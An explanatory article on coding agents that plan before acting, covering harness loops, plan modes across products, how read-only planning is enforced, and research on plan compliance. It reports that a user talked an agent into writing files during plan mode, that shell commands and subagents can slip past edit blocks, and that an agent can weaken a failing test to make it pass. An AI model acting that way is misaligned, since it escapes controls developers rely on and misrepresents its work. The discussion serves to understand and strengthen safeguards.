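# Coding agents that plan before acting: how they work, where they succeed, and the risks of file access

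## What is a coding agent, and what does planning first mean?

A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it read files, edit them and execute commands until a programming task is done. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor, a code editor with an agent inside it, are among the best known. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent searches the project, changes files and runs the tests. Many of these products can also plan first, which means the agent investigates and writes a plan, then changes the project only after the user has approved the plan.

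### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. In a coding agent, a second program, the harness, supplies the model's instructions, carries out its actions and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model acts by producing a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as read a particular file or run a particular command. The harness executes the call or refuses it.

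Suppose three files in a project use a setting `timeout`, and the user wants to rename it `request_timeout`. The harness sends the model this request together with its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model first calls a tool to search the Python files for `timeout`. The harness runs the search and returns two matching files. The model then makes tool calls to read and edit both files and run the tests. One test fails, and the error message mentions a configuration file, which the search missed because it covered only Python files. The model reads and edits that file too, then runs the tests again, and they pass. Finally, it outputs a short message to the user with no tool call, and the loop ends. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Code and Codex share this design, in which the loop ends when the model delivers a result instead of requesting another action.

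Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance. The failed test determined what came next, and this dependence on results is a large part of what makes the system an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts a system as a harness only if it has both an adaptive loop and control over what the model may do. Agentless, a research system that always locates the fault, repairs it and checks the repair in that order, would presumably not qualify. It still did about as well as agent loops on one benchmark of real bug reports, as Barbaste and colleagues point out, so an adaptive loop does not always improve results.

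Harnesses vary widely in size. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five, which range from 4 tools by default in OpenHands CLI to 34 in Gemini CLI. Mini-SWE-Agent is smaller still, with about 100 lines of Python and a single tool that runs shell commands. Barbaste and colleagues note that it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. They attribute the extra code in commercial products mostly to safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility.

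The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The request, the instructions, the file contents and the test output in the example all have to fit in it. When a long job fills the window, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. A user who typed "leave the billing folder alone" two hours ago cannot count on that instruction still being there. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads.

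An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one task. For the renaming job, it would consist of nine tool calls, their results, and the first and last messages. Claude Code saves this record, which Anthropic calls a transcript, as a plain text file on the user's disk. Much of what researchers know about how agents fail comes from reading trajectories.

### From completion to agents

Two older kinds of coding assistant are still widely used. Code completion suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types. A chat assistant answers questions in text, and the user makes any changes to the code. In *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex*, van der Lee (2026) describes starting out this way with ChatGPT, which could explain a problem or propose code, but van der Lee still had to transfer the answer into the project by hand. For the renaming job, completion would suggest the new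 name in the open file, a chat assistant would list the edits to make, and an agent would make them.

Some chat assistants can read a user's project, but only agents can also act on it. For example, GitHub Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's editor VS Code, has an "Ask" setting that can look through the user's files. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* specifies that this setting never writes or executes anything.

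Coding agents come in terminal, editor, desktop and cloud versions. The terminal is the window where programmers type commands, and the cloud means the vendor's servers. These versions used to be separate products, so choosing a product also meant choosing a version. By November 2026, according to van der Lee's comparison, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each worked in both an editor and a terminal, and each could run on the user's machine or in the cloud. The risks of file access depend much less on the interface than on where the files are and whose privileges the agent uses.

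| Kind of agent | Where the files are | Whose privileges it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | On the user's computer, in the folder where the agent started | The user's own account on that computer |
| Editor | On the user's computer, in the open project | The same |
| Desktop app for coding, working locally | On the user's computer, sometimes in a second working copy of the project | The same |
| Cloud | In a copy of the project on a remote machine | An account on that machine, plus any service the user has connected, such as GitHub |
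| Desktop agent for office work | In folders on the user's computer that the user has attached | The desktop app opens files under the user's account; code runs in a virtual machine |

The first row is the main concern. An agent in the terminal treats the folder where it started, its working directory, as the project, but it runs commands as the user. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Without a further barrier, the operating system cannot distinguish the agent's deletions from the user's.

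Cloud agents, by contrast, run away from the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Codex web*, Codex sets up a separate container for each task, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the code. The container does not automatically have access to the user's local files, running programs or private network. This protects the user's computer, but the agent can lack something on it that the task requires. Van der Lee, who builds mobile apps with Xcode, which runs only on Macs, found that an early Codex cloud agent could neither compile nor test them. Cloud agents can still affect work outside the container, because users connect their GitHub accounts to let them propose changes to shared code.

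### Desktop agents for people who do not program

Anthropic's Claude Cowork works the same way on documents and folders. The user attaches one or more folders to a session, and the agent can then read, create and change files anywhere inside them, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a design in which the loop runs on the user's computer, while shell commands and any code the model writes run on the same computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

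Legouge (2026) reported in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* that since October 6, 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro and Max subscriptions have run on Anthropic's servers, and users can no longer keep them on their own computers. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud* that the deadline did not apply to Team and Enterprise customers. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic explained the change in a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, saying that people disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and speed, and the fact that work stopped when they closed the laptop.

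In Cowork's new arrangement, the model and the virtual machine both run in the cloud, but the desktop app gets any files they need from the user's device. The arrangement therefore does not fit neatly into either of the last two rows of the table. Scheduled tasks that use local files need the desktop app to be open.

The boundary between these tools and ordinary chatbots is also disappearing. In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent with Codex built in, and turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to reports collected in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026). In September, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was merging the two, beginning with the Pro and Max plans. Someone who opens a chat app to tidy up a folder of invoices may well be using a coding agent without having looked for one.

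### Three things called planning

"The agent plans" can mean at least three things, and vendors do not keep them apart.

Planning can refer to the reasoning that a model writes out for itself before it answers. Anthropic calls this extended thinking. Claude Code displays it in grey italics, but the agent goes straight on to its next action without anyone approving it. In the renaming example, the model might reason that tests often contain setting names too.

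It can also refer to a to-do list that the agent keeps while it works. PromptLayer's *Claude Code* (2025) uses this sense when it describes how Claude Code planned through such lists. The list for the example might read: change the two Python files, change the configuration file, run the tests. It helps the agent keep its place and lets the user follow along, but the work is already under way.

Planning first can also mean writing a plan that the user approves before the agent edits anything. Such a plan would list the three files and the order of the changes, and perhaps include a question that the request left open, such as whether the old name should keep working for people who already have it in their settings. OpenAI defines a plan in Codex as "proposed or tracked steps", which covers both this sense and the to-do list.

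Strictly speaking, planning first means that the agent writes a plan and the user approves it before the agent acts. A plan mode is the setting that produces this plan. In this mode, the agent investigates and writes, and the harness instructs it not to change the project until the user agrees, or in some products prevents it from doing so. The plan usually goes in a plan file, a text document that the agent later works from.

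A user can get something similar by typing "propose a plan and wait for my approval". Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* gives a sample request like this and warns that it guides the agent's behaviour but doesn't change the session's permissions. Microsoft also separates approving a plan from approving the actions that carry it out. For example, a user may agree to a plan to rename a setting but still want the harness to ask before each command.

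A job as small as the renaming probably doesn't need this much planning. Cursor's *Plan mode* recommends using the mode for complex features, unclear requirements and tasks that touch many files, and skipping it for quick changes.

### From ReAct to plan modes

The loop predates the products. ReAct (2022) had language models alternate between reasoning and action, a pattern that Barbaste and colleagues say underpins most current agents. Plan-and-Solve (2023) had a model write out a plan before solving a problem. SWE-agent (2024) gave models file-viewing and editing tools designed for them rather than for people. None of the three required a person to read and approve a plan.

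Plan modes added that person, and they spread through commercial products in 2025. That December, the programmer Armin Ronacher analyzed Claude Code's plan mode in a blog post and noted that a rival, Amp, was already removing its own. GitHub (2026) added a plan mode to Copilot's terminal version in January 2026 and described it as one of the features users had requested most. In March, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) announced in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* that Google had enabled one by default for all users of its terminal agent.

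OpenDev, the terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), is built around the older ReAct loop and adds a newer plan mode. In plan mode, it hands the request to a second agent that can only read. Once the user approves the resulting plan, the main agent carries it out with full access to its tools. If the work turns up something unexpected, the user can go back and plan again.

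Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex all have a plan mode. In Codex, the user types `/plan`, as OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* shows. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes one for Junie, the company's agent, and Replit has one for people who build apps in the browser. Shift+Tab leads to plan mode in Claude Code, Cursor, Junie and the terminal versions of Copilot and Gemini. In the forum thread *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, users of Google's editor Antigravity complained that the plan mode button had vanished, but a user in another thread, *I couldn't see Mode Selector in agent side panel chat in antigravity*, suggested looking for it behind the "+" sign.

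Some developers want to plan first but do not want a separate mode for it. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, concluded that without the mode he had mostly been missing a custom prompt, some reminders and a few examples. He objects to the extra user interface and prefers to have the agent ask him questions and to work out the plan with it in an ordinary file that he can see and edit. He also uses pi, an agent that has no plan mode.

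Nadeem (2026) goes further in *Plan mode is dead*, despite having built a desktop coding app, Nuanced, around planning. Nadeem argues that plan modes were useful for giving the agent precise enough instructions and for helping people understand what they were building. Nadeem thinks better models are making the first use unnecessary, while the second matters more than ever. But a long generated document is a poor way to do this, and early users of Nuanced had little interest in reading one. The app also made people finish thinking before they had tried anything, though a first attempt often shows them what they want. This is one founder's account of one failed product, and Nadeem describes Nuanced's specifications as long, so a shorter plan might have fared better.

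## How does a plan-first agent get from a request to edited files?

Suppose a developer runs a small web application for notes. Deleting a note removes it from the database permanently, and the developer wants people to be able to recover their notes. The usual solution is to add a `deleted_at` column to the notes table. Deleting a note then fills in the date and leaves the row in place, and a new trash page lists every note that has a date. Every other feature that reads notes, such as search and export, now has to skip the deleted ones, and it is easy to forget to update one of these features.

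The developer starts Claude Code in the project's folder and types `/plan let users recover deleted notes`. Other agents go through much the same stages but differ in how strictly they prevent changes before approval.

### Entering plan mode

By this point, the context window already contains Claude Code's standing instructions, its notes from earlier sessions and CLAUDE.md, the file in which the project's developers keep their conventions. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which the agent fixes a login bug, and gives illustrative sizes in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). The notes example would go through the same stages, plus the planning that the simulation leaves out.

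| Stage | What enters the context window | Tokens in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Standing instructions, project conventions, names of extra tools | 7,850 |
| Request | The developer's sentence | 45 |
| Entering plan mode | Instructions for planning | Not simulated |
| Reading and searching | File contents and search results | 6,900 for four files, 600 for one search |
| Delegated research | The subagent's report only | 420, after the subagent read 6,100 |
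| Questions and plan | The developer's answers and the text of the plan | Not simulated |
| Editing | The changed passages | 400 and 600 for two files |
| Testing | The output of the tests | 1,200 |
| Reporting | The agent's closing message | 400 |

The developer sees only part of this. For example, the terminal shows that the agent read a file, but not the contents the model received.

Typing `/plan` adds the planning instructions. Ronacher, who published excerpts in December 2025, found that the instructions forbade every edit except to the plan file and laid out four phases. The agent should first understand the request by reading code and asking questions, then design an approach, review it against what the user wanted, and write the final plan. Claude Code also repeatedly reminds the agent that it is in read-only mode.

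The agent can switch to plan mode on its own, because it enters and leaves the mode through tool calls. *Claude Code Tools* (2025), a list of the 18 tools available on December 9, 2025, includes one for each action. xAI's terminal agent, Grok Build, can also start planning when a task looks ambiguous, and according to xAI's documentation it does so without a permission prompt. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a more cautious design for the company's desktop agent, CoCo, which shows a dialog that lets the user decline the switch.

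### Reading, searching and delegating

The agent next looks for all the code that works with notes. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code usually does this by running the standard search commands `find` and `grep` in the shell, according to Anthropic. On Windows, it has dedicated search tools. When a command prints a lot of output, the model receives a preview and the path to a file containing the rest.

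For a broad question such as "which parts of the application read the notes table?", the agent can delegate the search to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The main agent receives only the subagent's final report. In the simulated session, that report is 420 tokens, compared with 6,100 for the files themselves, which leaves more room for the main job. But if the subagent overlooked the export, the main agent couldn't tell from the report. Perhaps for this reason, the planning instructions that Ronacher published tell the main agent to read the most important files itself before it settles on a plan.

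Claude Code's built-in subagent for this kind of search, Explore, cannot use the tools for writing or editing files. It also starts without CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic says keeps research fast and cheap. If that file records that notes older than a year are stored in a second table, Explore won't have that information unless the main agent passes it on. Ordinary subagents also cannot ask the developer questions.

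### Keeping the planning stage read-only

To write a realistic plan, the agent should check which columns the notes table has. It can do this by running the database's command-line program, but the same program can also change or empty the table. A plan mode that allows the program needs some safeguard against this, while one that forbids it leaves the agent with less information for its plan.

The simplest way to keep an agent from editing files while it plans is to include an instruction in the prompt. *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026) shows Codex sending the model the task together with a read-only constraint. This works only as long as the model follows the instruction. In the Cursor forum post *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt reported persuading the agent to write files during plan mode and asked Cursor to enforce the limit through file permissions.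 A reply suggested that Cursor had since dealt with the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI advised Codex users who wanted to plan without making changes to choose read-only permissions, which are set separately from the planning prompt.

Other products remove the editing tools during planning. The plan mode of Continue, an open-source coding assistant, lets the agent read and search but removes file editing and the terminal. Kipruto and colleagues also describe Gemini CLI's plan mode as restricting the agent to a subset of its tools. This is a much firmer guarantee than an instruction, because the agent cannot misuse a tool that the harness won't run. However, the guarantee covers only the tools that are removed. Continue's agent can still use every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and a user may well have connected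 one that can write to a database.

AgentScope, a framework for building agents, allows only the tools on a list while the agent is planning. It has a separate tool for writing the plan, because the general file-writing tool would let the model write anywhere. It also blocks the shell by default, because its plan mode checks tools by name and cannot distinguish a command that lists files from one that deletes them. With the shell blocked, the agent in the notes example would have to infer the table's columns from the code.

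Grok Build rejects every edit except to the plan file, even if the user has chosen to approve everything automatically, but xAI warns that shell commands can still write to files. OpenCode, an open-source agent, similarly denies its planning agent edits outside a folder for plans, and according to AgentScope, OpenCode relies on the prompt to keep the shell read-only. Blocking edits prevents what is probably the most common mistake, where the agent starts on the implementation with its editing tools, but it doesn't guarantee that the project stays unchanged. AgentScope offers the same arrangement as an option and recommends combining it with a sandbox.

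The remaining method is to examine each shell command. Snowflake allows read-only commands such as `ls` and `git log`, and database queries that read data without changing it. That would suit the notes example well, although the agent could not install or build anything to test an idea. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands. As Anthropic described in November 2026, an approval classifier reviews other shell commands by default when auto mode is available. Claude Code asks the user if auto mode is unavailable or the user has turned off its use during planning.

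These two kinds of review give different guarantees. When Claude Code asks the user, commands outside the read-only set run only with the user's consent, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads them. The classifier mainly checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the request, not whether it changes anything, so a command that writes a harmless file could presumably pass.

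Both AgentScope and Grok Build acknowledge that a subagent started during planning does not inherit the ban on edits, and AgentScope lists this as a known gap. Anyone relying on the ban would need to restrict subagents too.

### Does Claude Code enforce its plan mode?

In December 2025, Ronacher found that Claude Code still had its editing tools in plan mode, though he had expected the mode to make its tools read-only. The agent seemed to use one of the editing tools to write its own plan. As far as he could tell, the rest of plan mode was prompting.

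According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, Claude Code is stricter and blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The exception is interactive terminal sessions in which "bypass permissions", a mode that skips nearly all checks, is available. In these sessions, Claude Code still instructs the agent to plan without editing, but if the agent attempts edits or commands anyway, they run without asking the user for approval. A few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, still require confirmation.

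One startup option for Claude Code adds bypass permissions to the modes that the user can switch to later. Starting a session this way removes the block on edits during planning, even if the user never switches to bypass permissions. The block remains in VS Code's chat panel and in runs without an interactive terminal.

Anthropic may have added the block after Ronacher wrote. Or he may have been looking at the kind of session that the exception now covers, since he describes himself as a devoted user of "YOLO mode", which gives the agent all permissions. Either way, his finding shouldn't be taken as a description of the current default.

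### Questions and the plan file

By now the agent has found questions the request left open, such as how long a deleted note should remain recoverable and whether the export should include deleted notes. Claude Code can ask these as multiple-choice questions, and the developer can pick an answer or type a different one. GitHub Copilot's terminal version has a similar tool, which the agent uses to ask about the scope of a feature and confirm its assumptions.

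Claude Code waits for the developer to answer its questions unless an optional timer is set, in which case the agent proceeds on its own judgement when the time runs out. The timer is convenient when the developer is away, but the agent may end up guessing what the developer wants.

Suppose the developer chooses 30 days and says that exports should leave deleted notes out. The agent's plan might then look like this:

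```
Recoverable deletion

Deleted notes move to a trash page and can be restored for
30 days. Search and export leave them out.

1. Add deleted_at to schema.sql and write a migration for
   existing databases.
2. In notes.py, make both delete functions set deleted_at.
3. Skip deleted notes in search.py and export.py.
4. Add trash.html with a Restore button.
5. Add a daily job in notes.py that removes notes deleted
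   more than 30 days ago.

Check: extend test_notes.py to delete a note, confirm that
search and export omit it, restore it and find it again.
```

A migration is a script that changes the structure of an existing database. The plan names seven files, including the migration. Only the final cleanup job permanently deletes data.

Claude Code saves plans in a dedicated folder in the user's home directory unless the user sets another location. Cursor also saves plans in the home directory by default. It opens each plan as a document the user can edit and has a button for moving it into the project. Snowflake's agent saves the plan in a folder inside the project and follows any changes the user makes to it before clicking Build.

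### What real plan files contain

Some developers store plans alongside their code, where researchers can study them. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub projects for Markdown files in the plan folders of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. It found 85 files in just 10 projects. Cursor's folders held 72, Claude Code's held 13 and Gemini's held none.

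The plans averaged 876 words and ranged from 116 to 5,227, so the example above is short. Two researchers coded the main sections of each plan by the kind of information they contained. The counts below are the numbers of plans with at least one section of each kind.

| Kind of information | Plans, out of 85 | What it could be for recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 | Add the column, change the delete functions |
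| Files and locations | 46 | `notes.py`, `search.py`, `export.py` |
| Testing and validation | 40 | Restore a note and check that search finds it |
| Project context | 29 | How deletion works at present |
| Architecture and design | 26 | A date column, not a second table for deleted notes |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 | Notes stay recoverable for 30 days |
| Tooling and build configuration | 20 | The command that runs the migration |
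| Analysis and findings | 18 | Two functions delete notes, not one |
| Task breakdown | 13 | A checklist for the agent |

The most common purpose, with 20 plans, was refactoring or migration, which means restructuring existing code or moving to different tools. Another 12 plans were for new features, 12 for tests and only 6 for fixing bugs. None was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring designs.

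Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan is probably underspecified if it lacks implementation steps, file locations or a way to test the result. By that standard, more than half of the plans they found fall short, since 45 have no section on testing, though some of these may mention tests in passing under another heading. The suggestion is sensible, but the study didn't measure whether plans with all three parts led to better code.

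These plans can't be treated as typical, because one Salesforce project supplied 66 of the 85, and a single developer contributed 64 of those. Implementation steps were still the most common kind of content in the other plans, but there are only 19 of them. Claude Code and Cursor save plans outside the project by default, so most plans probably never reach GitHub. Those that do seem to be for temporary use, since 78 of the 85 appeared in a single commit and nobody revised them.

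The search also left out specification-first tools, which divide the plan into several documents and keep them in other folders. GitHub's Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit, has the agent write a specification of what the software should do, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, before it writes any code. Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, similarly goes from requirements to a design to tasks. For the notes application, the requirements would say that a user can restore a note for 30 days, and the `deleted_at` column would appear only in the design. The developer can then settle the behaviour before considering technical choices, but the process produces a lot of documentation for a feature as small as a trash page.

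### What approval changes

When the plan is ready, Claude Code displays it and asks how to proceed. The developer can press Ctrl+G to edit the plan first, or send the agent back to planning with comments. Approving the plan does two things at once, because it accepts the approach and also chooses the permission mode for the work that follows. Anthropic documents these choices:

| Choice | File edits in the project | Shell commands |
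|---|---|---|
| Yes, and use auto mode | Most run without review | The classifier reviews most of them |
| Yes, auto-accept edits (if auto mode is unavailable) | Most run without a prompt | Common file commands, including deletion, run inside the project; most others need consent |
| Yes, and switch to bypass permissions (replaces the auto option if the session started with bypass enabled) | Run without a prompt | Run without a prompt, with a few exceptions |
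| Yes, manually approve edits | The developer reviews each one | Most need consent, apart from read-only commands |
| No, keep planning | Planning continues | Planning continues |

The new mode applies to the whole session, not just to the steps in the plan. For example, the agent might decide halfway through that `archive.py`, an old file the plan never mentioned, is no longer needed. With edits accepted automatically, the agent can delete the file without asking because it is inside the project. If the developer had chosen to approve edits manually, the agent would have asked first.

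The effect of approving a plan depends on the mode the session started in. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, so a developer who plans and then picks auto mode returns to the original mode. A developer who started in manual mode and then picks auto mode gives up most of the permission prompts they would otherwise have seen.

A developer can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches to the next mode, so it can be used to leave plan mode. At the approval prompt, however, it approves the plan, and the developer has to press Esc first to leave without approving.

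In two other agents, Snowflake's and Grok Build, the user reviews the plan, but the plan doesn't limit what the agent may do afterwards. Clicking Build in Snowflake's agent switches it back to a mode with full access to its tools. In Grok Build, a user who has turned on automatic approval must still review the plan, but automatic approval resumes once planning ends.

### Editing, testing and reporting

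After approval, Claude Code reads the plan file back from disk and starts work. Its editing tool replaces one piece of text with another. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must appear only once unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. In `notes.py`, the line that deletes a note appears twice, once for single notes and once for deleting several together. An edit that gives only that line as the old text would fail. The agent has to include enough surrounding code to show which one it means, or replace both.

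Claude Code also checks that the agent is working from the file's current contents. If the developer has edited `notes.py` since the agent read it, Claude Code can still apply the change as long as the old text matches exactly and unambiguously. Otherwise, the agent must read the file again.

The agent then runs the tests. Each command has a two-minute limit by default, and the agent can ask for up to ten. One existing test fails because it deletes a note and checks that its row is gone from the database. The new code is right and the test is out of date, so the agent changes the test. The developer should review that edit carefully, since an agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening it. The edit would have been easier to judge if the plan had mentioned the old test.

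Finally, the agent reports what it changed and that the tests pass. If the developer dislikes the result, Claude Code can restore the files from copies it made before editing them, but Anthropic notes that this does not reverse changes to remote systems such as databases. Cursor has a similar feature and recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again.

### What a long session loses

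If all this fills the context window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary of the developer's requests, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks. The summary omits the full output of commands and the model's intermediate reasoning. In the simulated session, a summary of about 1,700 tokens replaces about 14,400 tokens of conversation.

As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code then reloads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. For any file longer than 5,000 tokens, it gives only the path. The plan for the notes application touches seven files, so the agent would know at least two of them only through the summary until it opened them again. Rules that apply to one part of the project also go into the summary, but Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md in full.

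The plan file helps here because it stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. The agent can still find the 30-day limit if it is in the plan, but it will lose an instruction given only in conversation, such as letting administrators still delete notes permanently, unless the summary includes it. Developers can add such decisions to the plan file or tell Claude Code what the summary should focus on. The problem arises later with newer models that have context windows of a million tokens.

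Claude Code also has a setting that lets the developer clear the planning conversation when approving the plan. The agent then starts the work with a nearly empty context window, so anything it needs from the planning stage has to be in the plan or the code.

### An ordinary prompt or a built-in mode?

Ronacher argues against a special mode. The planning prompt was shorter than he had expected, and he points out that anyone could save a version of it as a custom command. In limited testing, he saw little difference in how the agent used its tools with the mode on or off. For the notes application, his method would put an ordinary `trash-plan.md` in the project folder, where it would be easier to find and revise than in a hidden folder.

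He found one part hard to reproduce, the approval prompt at the end. His complaint about hidden files matters less now that Claude Code can open the plan in an editor and save plans in a folder the user chooses.

The main argument for a built-in plan mode is enforcement. A typed request to plan first doesn't change the agent's permissions, and it may be lost when a long session is summarised, whereas Claude Code keeps repeating its plan-mode reminders. A team can also make plan mode the default for a project's terminal sessions, so developers don't have to remember to ask for a plan.

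Ronacher's method probably produces plans about as well as the built-in mode does, and a developer who prefers it can combine it with read-only permissions. If the agent could do damage before anyone approves its plan, the built-in mode is the better choice, provided it really blocks changes. For developers who, like Ronacher, grant the agent every permission, Claude Code's plan mode is still essentially prompting.

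## Does planning first improve the agent's code?

Planning has helped weak models solve more programming tasks, and a plan from a stronger model has helped them much more. With more capable models, experiments that compare results with and without planning have mostly found that it doesn't increase the number of tasks solved. Nobody corrected the agent's plan in any of these experiments, although allowing people to do so is much of the purpose of a plan mode.

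The largest study is about a simpler kind of plan, a fixed workflow that many harnesses include in the model's standing instructions. The steps are the same for every bug: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The harness doesn't enforce this workflow, so the agent can ignore it.

### How closely do agents follow a fixed plan?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, the research agent from 2024. They ran it with four models, mainly on the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the standard plan's four phases, the agent navigates the code to find the fault, reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails, patches the code, and validates the patch with tests.

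Their measure of plan compliance (PC) combines three fractions, for coverage of the plan (PPC), order (POC) and fidelity (PPF):

```
PPC = planned phases that occur / planned phases
POC = planned phases that first occur in the right order
      / planned phases
PPF = planned phases
      / (planned phases + unplanned phases that occur)
PC  = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)
```

POC is based on a list of the steps at which each phase first occurs, arranged in the plan's order. It depends on the longest increasing sequence in that list, which can skip numbers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that failed to fix the bug first navigated at step 5, reproduced the bug at step 1, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The list is 5, 1, 8, 10, and its longest increasing sequence has three numbers (1, 8, 10), so POC is 3/4. All four phases occurred, so PPC is 1. If the agent did nothing outside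 the plan, PPF is also 1 and PC is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

In another example, the agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without testing it, so its PPC is 1/2. A phase that never occurs can't be in the right order either, so POC is also 1/2, and PC falls to 0.63. A skipped phase therefore lowers both PPC and POC, while a misplaced one lowers only POC.

PPF also penalises useful additions. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, has a PPF of about 0.80, the score produced by one additional phase (4/5). In that phase it ran the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider good practice. A high score therefore means that the agent followed its instructions, which may not be the best way to fix the bug.

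| Model | Issues solved with the standard plan | PC in solved and failed runs | Effect of removing the plan | Issues solved only without the plan | The same, leaving out issues with unstable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 and 0.77 | Small loss | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 and 0.81 | Larger loss | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 and 0.72 | Largest loss | 11 | 7 |
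| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 and 0.90 | Small loss | 28 | 16 |

Compliance was barely higher in successful runs than in failed ones, and for GPT-5 mini it was slightly lower. The gap was wider on the hardest issues, where GPT-5 mini averaged 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. But an agent already working toward a correct fix may reach the later phases more easily, so these averages can't establish that following the plan caused the success. Changing the plan is a better way to test whether following it helps.

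### Removing, adding and reordering phases

All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, probably because they followed much of the same workflow without being told to. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, which often went straight from reading the code to patching it. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, even though it had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small when given one.

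Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. When they deleted only the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and solved notably fewer issues. Leaving a step out of a plan can apparently make a model less likely to take that step than if it had no plan. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the validation phase was missing, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught and revised. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse.

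DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. Without the reproduction phase, it produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues, which ended many runs early. But it also produced them on 413 issues when the only change was a request to summarise the work at the end, which should not have affected the repair. Its heavy losses may therefore be better evidence of the model's fragility in this harness than of which phases a plan needs. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small are stronger evidence against incomplete plans.

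Adding good advice to the plan didn't help much either. One version told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and the end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests, and their results hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, perhaps because it responded to the long test output by fixing the test environment instead of looking for the bug. The closing summary made almost no difference except with DeepSeek-R1.

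Another version put patching the bug before reproducing it. Devstral-small mostly reproduced the bug first anyway, and both it and GPT-5 mini solved somewhat fewer issues. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 issues, up from 191, but this gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues excluded issues with unstable results.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped most, increasing the number of solved issues for all four models. Liu and colleagues think the plan loses influence as file contents and error messages fill the context window, and that reminders counteract this. That is plausible, but average compliance rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, it fell from 0.72 without reminders to 0.42 with them. The reminders may help in ways the compliance score doesn't capture, such as stopping the agent from exploring unrelated folders.

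### Training habits, memorised fixes and chance

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to training. A model that has learned one way of fixing bugs tends to return to it regardless of the plan. They also suspect that some models were trained on the benchmark's issues or on successful solutions to them. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1 was also affected by training that rewarded short-term results. These explanations are informed guesses, because none has direct support from the models' training data.

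Models solved some issues only without a plan. Liu and colleagues inspected these runs and found that the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch, possibly because it had memorised the fix.

Chance accounts for many of these cases too. The researchers ran the standard plan three times, and GPT-5 mini had the same result every time on 401 of the 500 issues. DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 287, so its results on the other 213 varied even though nothing had changed between runs. A difference of a few issues is therefore weak evidence that one plan is better than another, and a developer's impression that planning worked once is weak evidence that it helps.

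The researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance fell by 13% on average, and the DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. Because the models could solve so few issues, this part of the study covers only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This selection favours the standard plan over the other seven settings, so the results provide very little evidence about which plan is best.

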